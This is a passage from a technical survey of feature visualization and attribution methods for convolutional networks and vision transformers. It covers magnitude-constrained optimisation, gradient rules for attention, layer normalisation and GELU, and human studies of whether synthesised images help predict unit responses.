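The method from *Feature Visualization* optimises an image's Fourier coefficients, scaling them so that low frequencies change faster than high ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that this method fails on modern architectures, however many random transformations they add. They used it to generate ten images for each of a ViT's 1000 classes. On average, the images had much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this excess with VGG or with LeNet, an early convolutional network.

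They suspect that the scaling stops working in very deep networks, where fine patterns eventually build up anyway. The explanation is plausible, but a ViT differs from VGG in much more than depth.

Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), writes each Fourier coefficient as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of a wave and the phase $\varphi$ is its position. MACO sets every $r$ to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

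$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the coefficients into an image, $a$ is the unit's activation, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The only transformations MACO uses are added noise and a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image.

A strip of four pixels shows what the constraint does. Suppose the strip contains a coarse wave, which rises and falls once, and a fine wave, which alternates from pixel to pixel. In photographs their typical strengths are 2 and 0.2. A unit has the weights 3, −2, 1, −2, so it responds to both waves but prefers the fine one. We can compare the best strip under MACO with the best strip of the same norm:

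| Constraint | Best strip (difference from average brightness) | Coarse wave | Fine wave | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm only | 2.02, −1.35, 0.67, −1.35 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 12.1 |
| Every magnitude | 2.2, −0.2, −1.8, −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

Erhan and colleagues' method fixes only the norm of the strip, so the fine wave becomes twice as strong as the coarse one. MACO can shift the waves but can't change their strengths, so they keep the relative strengths they would have in a photograph, and the strip activates the unit less than it does under Erhan and colleagues' method.

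Fel and colleagues synthesised 500 class images for each of three networks. One was FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts several patch sizes, and another was ResNetV2, a revised ResNet. They measured how far each image lay from real photographs of its class, using the network's intermediate layers. They also showed the images to six other classifiers. The last two columns average the six results:

| Network | Distance, MACO | Distance, older recipe | Recognised by other networks, MACO | Recognised by other networks, older recipe |
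|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 81% | 40% |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 64% | 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 91% | 38% |

MACO did better on every network, but the scores are not a reliable way to rank the architectures. The six other classifiers recognised ResNetV2's images most often, possibly because all six are convolutional. On a third measure, which compares the whole set of images with photographs, ResNetV2 had the worst score of the three networks and improved least.

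Fixing the magnitudes seems to help mainly in combination with the crops and noise. Fel and colleagues tested both methods on FlexiViT without random transformations. The distances were similar (707 for MACO and 736 for the older recipe, on a different scale from the table), and MACO was slightly worse on the third measure. With each method's own transformations, the distances were 618 for MACO and 673 for the older recipe, and MACO was clearly better on the third measure too.

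If a unit really does prefer a fine pattern, MACO's image will understate that preference, as the four-pixel example also shows. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a misleading feature may require an image with an unnatural mix of frequencies.

### Which numbers inside a vision transformer give readable images?

A typical ViT represents each image patch as a token of 768 numbers. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, key and value. How closely one token's query matches another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. A feed-forward layer then expands each token to 3072 numbers, applies a GELU to each number, and reduces the token back to 768.

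Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, applied activation maximisation to all of these parts. They chose one position in the list, added up its values over all patches, and maximised the sum. Their priors were a total variation penalty, jitter, random colour changes and added noise. Queries, keys and values gave fine-grained, unreadable patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. The 3072 numbers after the GELU gave readable images, which progressed with depth from textures to parts to objects, as in convolutional networks. The team obtained such images for 38 transformer models.

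Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that a list of 768 numbers is too short for everything the network represents, so each number mixes several concepts, while the longer list has room to separate them. Another explanation is that queries and keys affect the network only through their products. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (0.6, 0.8) have a product of 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the product is still 0.6. The first number in the query has changed from 1 to 0 without affecting the network, so it need not mean anything by itself. The same rotation applied to the inputs of a GELU would change the output, because a GELU acts on each number separately. Ghiasi and colleagues did not vary the length of the lists, so their results fit both explanations.

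They also found that ViTs depend less than convolutional networks on the fine detail in photographs. This is compatible with the fine patterns in Fel and colleagues' ViT images, because photographs contain little energy at high frequencies, and a network can ignore that small amount and still respond to a much stronger artificial pattern.

The units after the GELU usually respond where their feature appears in a photograph. In one example, a unit in the fifth layer responded to the patches of gravel around a lizard but not to the lizard. The last layer, however, spreads information across all the tokens. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the final classifier to a single patch token instead of the class token, the classifier was still right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the normal network. Methods that take position from a late layer, such as Grad-CAM, should therefore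 use a layer before the last one.

### One procedure for both kinds of network

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, by Hongbo Zhu and Angelo Cangelosi, applies the same search to three convolutional networks and a ViT. It optimises Fourier coefficients, including their magnitudes, for 1000 steps with random shifts, rotations and rescalings. For the class "ladybug", the images from all four networks had red and black spots. MobileNet, the smallest network, repeated the insect many times, ResNet-50 produced sharply outlined shapes, and the ViT's images were more diffuse and harder to interpret.

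These results suggest that Fel and colleagues went too far in saying that the older recipe fails on modern architectures. But Zhu and Cangelosi show selected images and report no scores, so it is hard to tell how often the search succeeds.

They attribute the diffuse ViT images mainly to attention, which connects distant patches from the first layer onward. They also note that larger networks tended to give more abstract images, and the ViT has 86 million weights while ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. The choice of units may matter in the hidden layers, where they maximised numbers from the 768-number tokens rather than those after the GELU. That choice cannot explain the diffuse class images, because a class score is the same kind of target in every network.

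Zhu and Cangelosi also used gradient ascent to find slight changes to a photograph that make a network misclassify it. For the ViT, these changes formed a visible grid, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to the patches. Cutting an image into patches of 16 pixels is equivalent to a convolution with filters 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16. This convolution covers every pixel once, but pixels at different places in a patch have different weights, so the gradient can repeat every 16 pixels. ViTs have no max-pooling, but they have the largest stride of the networks discussed so far.

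### Features instead of single units

If one unit mixes several concepts, even a perfect search will give an image that is hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore begun to replace single units with features from a sparse autoencoder, which turns a layer's activations $x$ into a long, mostly inactive list $z$. One common version is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

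where TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests whether such features are easier to understand than single units. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated pictures of both without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret in every layer of a ViT. One feature in the sixth layer responded to the foreheads of various animals. A feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell inside a single patch. The pictures were photographs and patches that excited the feature or unit, so the ratings don't show how easy synthesised images would be to interpret.

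*SALVE* does synthesise images for such features, using a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image began as noise, then showed rough circles, and finally objects with a golf ball's dimpled surface. *SALVE* uses a variant of Grad-CAM to locate its ViT's features in photographs.

Each feature's value before TopK is a weighted sum of the layer's units, so its gradient is easy to compute. After TopK, a feature outside the $k$ largest has a gradient of zero, so a search that starts from noise may never get going. Maximising the value before TopK avoids this, just as Erhan and colleagues avoided the flat parts of the sigmoid by maximising the weighted sum. Sparse features still don't solve the problem of fine patterns, because the gradient passes through the same layers below.

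### What attention, normalisation and GELU do to a gradient

We can compute a plain saliency map for a ViT without a new rule, because every layer has a derivative. Problems arise when a method divides a class score among the patches, as gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do.

Attention weights alone are not a reliable explanation of a prediction. As *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out, a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the predicted class. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value near zero contributes almost nothing. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers, gives the same map for every class.

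Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, write the output of one attention step as a sum over tokens, $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is a token's attention weight and $v_i$ its value. This looks like an exact division, but the weights also depend on the tokens. If $s_i$ is the token's score before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = a_i\,(v_i - o)$$

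In a toy example, two patches have the numbers 2 and 1, and each number serves as both score and value. The softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 1.73:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.86 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| The same, with attention weights held constant | 1.46 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

The first total is too high. Patch 2 also gets very little credit, because raising its number draws attention away from patch 1, which has the larger value.

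Layer normalisation causes a more serious problem. It subtracts a token's mean from each of its numbers and divides by the token's standard deviation. Doubling every number in the token therefore changes nothing, and it follows that gradient times input always adds up to zero. For the token (0, 1, 5), the third output is 1.39, but gradient times input gives 0, −0.055 and 0.055. If we hold the standard deviation constant, we get 0, −0.15 and 1.54, which add up to 1.39. A ViT normalises the class token just before the final linear layer, so at that point gradient times input adds up to zero for every class score. (This ignores a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

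GELU's gate, $\Phi(x)$, also depends on the input. In the earlier example with three GELUs, the output was −2.47, but gradient times input adds up to −1.79. The soft gate with $\tau = 1$ treats $\Phi(x)$ as constant, and its contributions add up to −2.47. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the corresponding choice in LRP the identity rule, which passes a unit's share through the activation function unchanged.

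Holding a factor constant restores the correct total in all three cases. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that existing methods can lose the correct total in transformers, and proposes a remedy of this kind, which it describes as detaching part of the forward computation. The resulting map no longer shows how a small change in the input would affect the output, and it can miss part of a patch's influence. For example, a patch with a value of zero gets no credit, even if it weakens the output by drawing attention away from other patches.

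### Three ways to change the backward pass

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) adapts LRP to transformers. The usual rule for ReLU networks fails because GELU can output negative values, so the method counts only products of input and weight that aren't negative. Skip connections cause another problem. If a layer adds 100 and −99 to get 1, dividing that 1 in proportion gives shares of 100 and −99, and such numbers can grow from layer to layer. The method rescales the two shares by their absolute sizes, to about 0.503 and 0.497. These are stable and still add up to 1, but they no longer show that the second part opposed the first.

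They then combine this relevance $R$ with the gradient of each attention matrix $A$:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}$$

In each of the $B$ blocks, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the parallel attention heads, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. The class token's row of $C$ gives one value per patch.

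Sixt and colleagues showed that long products of non-negative matrices can make explanations for different classes identical. In Chefer and colleagues' method, the matrices depend on the class through $\nabla A$ and $R$, so that argument doesn't apply directly. Chefer and colleagues report that their maps separate classes.

AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, propagates relevance all the way back to the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of it as $x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$, the input times a modified gradient of the score $z$. The modified gradient uses slightly different backward rules at non-linearities, attention and normalisation, so computing it takes one backward pass, as for an ordinary saliency map.

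*LibraGrad* (2024) also corrects the gradient itself, by removing some backward paths and rescaling others, so it can improve many existing methods. On MLP-Mixer, which mixes patches with fully connected layers instead of attention, it improved gradient times input by 21% to 28% on four measures, but HiResCAM by only about 1%. Since MLP-Mixer has no attention, GELU and layer normalisation must cause much of the problem by themselves.

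*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* extends LibraGrad to sparse features. It uses gradients to select the features that matter for a prediction, then measures how much of the class score remains when only those features stay active. The LibraGrad correction raised this share from 74.2% to 94.1% for a ViT, and from 52.2% to 82.3% for CLIP.

### High scores and black images

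Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, compared several methods on DeiT-Small, a small ViT. They used the insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in the order of their rank in the map:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.488 | 0.171 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 |
| Extremal Perturbation, a search for the best mask | 0.545 | 0.243 |
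| Direct search for the highest insertion score | 0.844 | 0.184 |

AttnLRP scores better than Chefer and colleagues' method on both the deletion and insertion tests, but most of its advantage is in deletion. A good deletion score can be misleading on its own. On VGG-16, for example, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods (0.039) but the worst insertion score (0.098).

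The last row shows that insertion can mislead too. Zhang and McMillan built this search to test the metric. It keeps various fractions of the image and adjusts which parts to keep so that the class score is as high as possible. To find out whether it depends on the photograph at all, they gave it a completely black image and asked for each of 999 classes in turn. The search could still draw patterns, because it blends the black image with a different plain colour. They counted the classes for which the requested class became the network's top prediction, first for the unrestricted search and then with two filters on its gradient:

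| Network | No filter | Two-sided filter | One-sided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.8% | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 100% | 0.1% | 20.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.5% | 0.1% | n/a |

These percentages measure how many classes the search can produce from an image without content, not the quality of ordinary gradient maps in each network. The unfiltered search resembles activation maximisation without a prior and produces fooling images about equally well for every architecture.

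The two-sided filter blocks any step that would move a hidden activation further from its value on the original image, and it works on every network. The one-sided filter, which restricts changes in only one direction, fails on AlexNet and VGG-16. Zhang and McMillan filtered only the convolutional layers in these networks, so the unfiltered fully connected layers may cause the failure. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 have no hidden fully connected layers, but they also differ from AlexNet and VGG-16 in other ways.

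Zhang and McMillan also removed the channels that had supported the original prediction and repeated the insertion test. On ResNet-50, the unrestricted search kept 82% of its score, while Grad-CAM kept 43%. The search had raised the class score mostly through features that the network had not needed to classify the photograph.

### The same architecture with different training

Comparing VGG with a ResNet or a ViT cannot show whether architecture causes the difference in the images, because the trained weights differ as well. A better control keeps the architecture and changes the training. Adversarial training does this by making the network classify images correctly even after the worst small change $\delta$:

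$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

A linear score shows how this changes the gradient. Suppose images of a class have a coarse feature of 1 and a fine pattern of 0.1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.3. The worst change leaves 0.7 and −0.2:

| Weights, and so the gradient | Score on the original | Score after the attack |
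|---|---|---|
| 1 for both features | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 for the coarse feature, 0 for the fine one | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Using the fine pattern lowers the loss in ordinary training but raises it in adversarial training. When a network ignores the pattern, the pattern no longer appears in the saliency map or in the image that maximises the score.

Deep networks seem to behave similarly. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that input gradients follow visible features of the image much more closely in adversarially trained networks than in normally trained ones. Logan Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable images from adversarially trained networks in 2019, using gradient ascent without a strong prior. Fel and colleagues cite both groups as having observed that fine patterns are less common in these networks. ResNet-50's layers therefore do not make noisy images inevitable, and a strong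 prior partly compensates for how the network was trained.

Architecture still has an effect of its own. When Herdt and colleagues removed strides from trained ResNets, the hidden gradients became smoother. There is no common scale for comparing this effect with that of adversarial training, but adversarial training made synthesised images recognisable without a strong prior, so training probably accounts for more of the difference in those images. The comparison is less certain for ViTs because researchers often train them on more photographs than older networks, so both architecture and training differ.

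Adversarial training produces a different network, usually one that is less accurate on ordinary photographs, so its clearer images do not explain the original network. Even after adversarial training, methods that use gradient times input to divide a score among a ViT's patches need a changed backward rule, because gradient times input sums to zero across a layer normalisation whatever weights the network has learned.

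## Do the synthesised images help people predict what a unit does?

Researchers have mostly judged synthesised images by how natural or recognisable they look. A more demanding test is whether someone who has seen the images can predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Several teams have run such tests since 2020, usually comparing synthesised images with "natural examples", the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most strongly.

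### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced what became the standard test. One side of the screen shows reference images that strongly excite a feature map, and the other side shows images that weakly excite it. Between them are two new photographs, one from each extreme of the map's responses. The participant tries to choose the one that excites the map more, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

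The experiment used feature maps from a broad range of GoogLeNet's layers and from every type of branch in its Inception modules. The synthesised images were made with the *Feature Visualization* method, which combines random transformations with a search over waves. The natural examples came from ImageNet.

| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy, synthesised | Accuracy, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
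| First, 10 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Participants in the first experiment who saw no reference images scored close to chance, so the synthesised images do contain useful information. But natural examples helped more, and participants who saw them gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and with more confidence. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Scores were only slightly higher for feature maps that looked especially easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

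The test may favour natural examples because the two new images are also photographs. A participant could match them to the examples by colour or background without working out what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a network handles natural inputs. That is a fair answer if we want to understand how a classifier behaves on photographs, but it doesn't settle whether synthesised images would help more than natural examples when the inputs are unusual.

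Borowski and colleagues also made the task as easy as they could by choosing new photographs that activated the unit most and least strongly. Their accuracy figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve on typical photographs.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

The main argument for synthesised images is that they separate causes from correlations. Dogs' eyes almost always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so natural examples may not show which of the two activates a unit. According to *Feature Visualization*, a search that starts from noise should add only what raises the activation.

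Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this argument on GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a plain colour. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

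Fifty online participants took the test in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesised images | 67% |
| Nine natural examples, five natural examples with four synthesised images, or nine photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |

Participants scored above chance even without reference images because some answers are easy to guess. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area. Reference images raised participants' accuracy by about seven percentage points, and synthesised images helped no more than photographs did.

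This test is weaker evidence against synthesised images than the first, because it found no difference rather than a clear disadvantage. Each average has a margin of error of about three to five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. It was also difficult for everyone, including two of the researchers, who scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. A large square may be too coarse to separate an eye from the face around it.

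### Do newer networks have clearer units?

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network on which the recipe had been developed. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the standard test on nine networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B, and two CLIP models, one built on a ResNet-50 and one on a ViT.

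More than 1900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks. With natural examples, people were right around 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and they did worse on ConvNeXt and ViT, although the networks' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%.

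Natural examples helped people predict a unit's responses better than synthesised images did on every network where the researchers tested both. They did not synthesise images for the ViTs, because they thought one step in Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure was hard to justify. For the other networks, they adjusted the number of search steps and the strength of the term that makes the images differ, so that the images excited their units to a comparable degree. The rest of the method still came from GoogLeNet, which may have put other architectures at a disadvantage. That can't explain the results with natural examples, which don't require synthesis.

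Adversarial training helped, as the clearer images described in the previous section would suggest. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher with synthesised images than every other network except GoogLeNet, but its natural examples were still far more useful than its synthesised ones.

The results also depended heavily on how easy the task was. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, the researchers replaced the most strongly activating new photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and used less extreme weakly activating ones too. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthesised images. Participants could therefore recognise the photographs that activated a unit most strongly without understanding its response to photographs that activated it slightly less.

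### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7000 units this way with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new photographs. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

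$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\alpha$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the answer. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The total in the square brackets is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is positive, so the program favours the correct photograph. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials.

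For units that people had already judged, the program's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. When the scores were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers then used the program to pick the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be easiest and hardest. As predicted, 236 new participants found the first group easier than the second.

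They applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The main analysis used natural examples, so it doesn't show how much synthesised images would help people predict what those networks' units do.

DreamSim uses no information about the network under study, yet it predicts human scores almost as well as the noise in those scores allows. People may therefore be solving much of the test by visual matching, without forming an idea of what the unit detects.

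### Answers by elimination

Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on all four of these studies. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a different team (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the standard test. Participants see images that activate the unit weakly, so they can reject a photograph because it resembles something the unit ignores, such as corn, without knowing what the unit responds to.

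To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation ranking, which reveal little about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a ViT with patches 32 pixels wide. The automated score probably has the same problem, since it also increases with similarity to the weak references.

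In the comparison of nine networks, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline. The conclusion depends on the correction, however. If participants understand a unit in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise do only as well as the baseline $b$, their accuracy is $k + (1-k)b$. Solving for $k$ gives nearly equal values:

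| Network | Accuracy | Baseline | Difference | Estimated $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 56.9% |

The control experiment is therefore a good reason not to rank these two networks by their raw scores, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

Colin and colleagues designed one test in which participants click on the part of a new photograph where they think a feature is active, and another in which they describe the feature in words. Neither test asks them to choose between two photographs. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image made with MACO, nine natural examples, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them.

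The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from class labels, CLIP and SigLIP from captions, and the two DINO models from images alone:

| Network | Click score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
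| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four models trained without class labels scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size that was trained with them. Their performance on other tasks did not explain the gap. Features that were active in a small area tended to be easier to understand. Participants saw synthesised images, photographs and heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the synthesised images contributed.

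Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately, so people's impressions are an unreliable substitute for testing their predictions. The same caution applies to the ratings of sparse features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, because the raters did not have to predict anything.

### Does the network process the images like photographs?

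In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared activations inside the network instead of testing people. They argue that if a synthesised image of a cat shows how a network recognises cats, it and a photograph of a cat should activate similar units in the layers leading up to the class score. They tested this on an unaltered GoogLeNet, using images synthesised for its class scores because the class labels define what those units should respond to.

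For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{same}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{diff}$), and pairs of a photograph and a synthesised image of the same class ($r_{syn}$). They then rescaled the last of these so that the photographs set the limits:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r_{syn} - r_{diff}}{r_{same} - r_{diff}}$$

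The similarity is 1 if the synthesised image is as similar to a photograph of its class as another photograph of that class would be, and 0 if it is no more similar than a photograph of a different class. If the three correlations were 0.30 for the same class, 0.20 for different classes and 0.21 for the synthesised image, the similarity would be 0.1.

The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of GoogLeNet's layers. A synthesised cat and a photograph of a cat had activations about as different as those of a cat and an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

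Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful image might differ from photographs in simple features such as colour. But the mismatch continued into the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns, so they conclude that synthesised images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

The measurements support the narrower conclusion that GoogLeNet processes these images very differently from photographs. A correlation over a whole layer gives equal weight to units that matter for the class score and units that don't. Strange colours and repeated fragments could change the responses of many irrelevant units even if the units for ears and whiskers responded normally. The higher similarity in the layers near the end of the network is also weaker evidence of normal processing than it looks, because the search maximises a class score computed from those layers.

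Like the randomisation tests for saliency maps, this check can reveal a problem but can't prove that a method is reliable. Geirhos and colleagues tested only the *Feature Visualization* recipe, and MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, might do better. Natural examples pass the check automatically because they are photographs.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also ask how well the results of a perfect search would let us predict a unit's response $f(x)$ to any other image. The search would find the images with the unit's highest and lowest responses, $x_{max}$ and $x_{min}$, and report the responses themselves, $f_{max}$ and $f_{min}$. Pixel values and responses both lie between 0 and 1.

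One safe strategy is to predict the midpoint, $(f_{max} + f_{min})/2$, for every image. Its error is never more than half the unit's range:

$$\max_x \left| f(x) - \frac{f_{max} + f_{min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}$$

The theorem shows that no rule for predicting responses from the four results can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, another unit of the same general type has the same four results, and the rule's worst error on that other unit is at least half the range. A second theorem shows that the four results aren't even enough to guarantee correctly predicting whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

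Two units with only two input pixels show the problem. The first computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the second $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$:

| Image | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both pixels white (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first pixel white (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both units have the same maximum and minimum, but they respond very differently to the third image. Stronger assumptions about the unit help only in very simple cases:

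| What we know about the unit | Can we predict its response? | Can we tell whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

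"No" here means that there is no guarantee for every unit of that type. Predictions can still usually be right, as they were for the participants who scored 82% with synthesised images. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible images and units, while trained units and natural photographs are much more restricted.

The result also depends on how the search limits the image. In the two-pixel example, the only limit is the range of pixel values. If the search instead fixed the image's norm, as Erhan and colleagues did, the two units would have different preferred images, but a single maximum still wouldn't be enough to describe a deep network.

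Geirhos and colleagues note that similar limits apply to natural examples, because two units can have the same top photographs and respond differently to the rest. The theorem therefore can't explain why natural examples did better in the human tests. Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images are misleading while its accuracy barely changes.

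### Using synthesised images beside natural examples

*Feature Visualization*, as quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, describes synthesised images as a building block that will never give a completely satisfactory understanding alone, and recommends combining them with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to use the images for exploring a network rather than confirming a hypothesis, and to always show photographs as well.

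There is little experimental evidence yet that adding synthesised images to photographs improves predictions. In the occlusion test, five photographs and four synthesised images together gave about the same accuracy as nine of either kind. That test was difficult and used only GoogLeNet, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on easier tasks or in other networks.

Natural examples are the better starting point for understanding responses to photographs. They work for any architecture without choosing a prior or search settings, and in these tests they did as well as synthesised images or better. However, they can show only combinations of features that occur in the dataset. If all the top photographs show dogs' faces and the synthesised image contains mostly eyes, a researcher has reason to suspect that the unit responds to eyes. Covering just the eyes in several photographs, and then just the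 rest of the face, would test this.
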